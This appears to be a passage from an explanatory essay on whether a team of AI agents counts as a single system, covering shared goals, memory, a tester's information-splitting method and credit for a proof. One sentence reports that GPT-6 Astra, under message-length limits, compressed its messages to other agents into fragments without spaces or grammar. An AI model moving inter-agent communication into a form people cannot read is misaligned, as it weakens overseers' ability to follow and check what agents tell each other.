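Teams of agents vary more. Typically, a lead agent divides a job among several others and combines their results. The lead agent sets the goal, and no person has to pass messages between the agents. How much memory they share depends on what they write to one another. According to Huxiu, engineers who had GPT-6 Astra manage a team found that when they limited the length of its messages, it compressed them into fragments without spaces or grammar. The other agents can use such messages only if they can work out what the fragments mean. If a lead agent handling an expense claim learned from a new email that the trip's dates had changed, it would have to tell the agent reading the receipts. Otherwise, the team would submit the wrong amount even though every member had done its own part correctly.

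A tester could find out how closely a team of agents is connected by giving each one a different piece of the information needed for a task. If the team succeeds only when a person collects the pieces, it is several systems. If it succeeds without a person but does much worse than one agent with all the information, the difference shows how much the team loses by having to communicate.

These conditions exclude a set of ten programs that are each perfect at one ability but exchange nothing. They don't settle whether the models behind the Navier–Stokes proof formed one system. If OpenAI's staff took the finished proof from the internal model and gave it to Astra to formalise, the two models were separate systems. If the models had passed drafts back and forth towards one goal, the pair would deserve the credit, although Astra alone still would not.

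A collection of agents from rival companies would probably fail the conditions on memory and goals, even if they often worked together without human help. Nilsson's employment test would still measure what the collection could do, because it counts the jobs that machines can do, regardless of how many machines do them.
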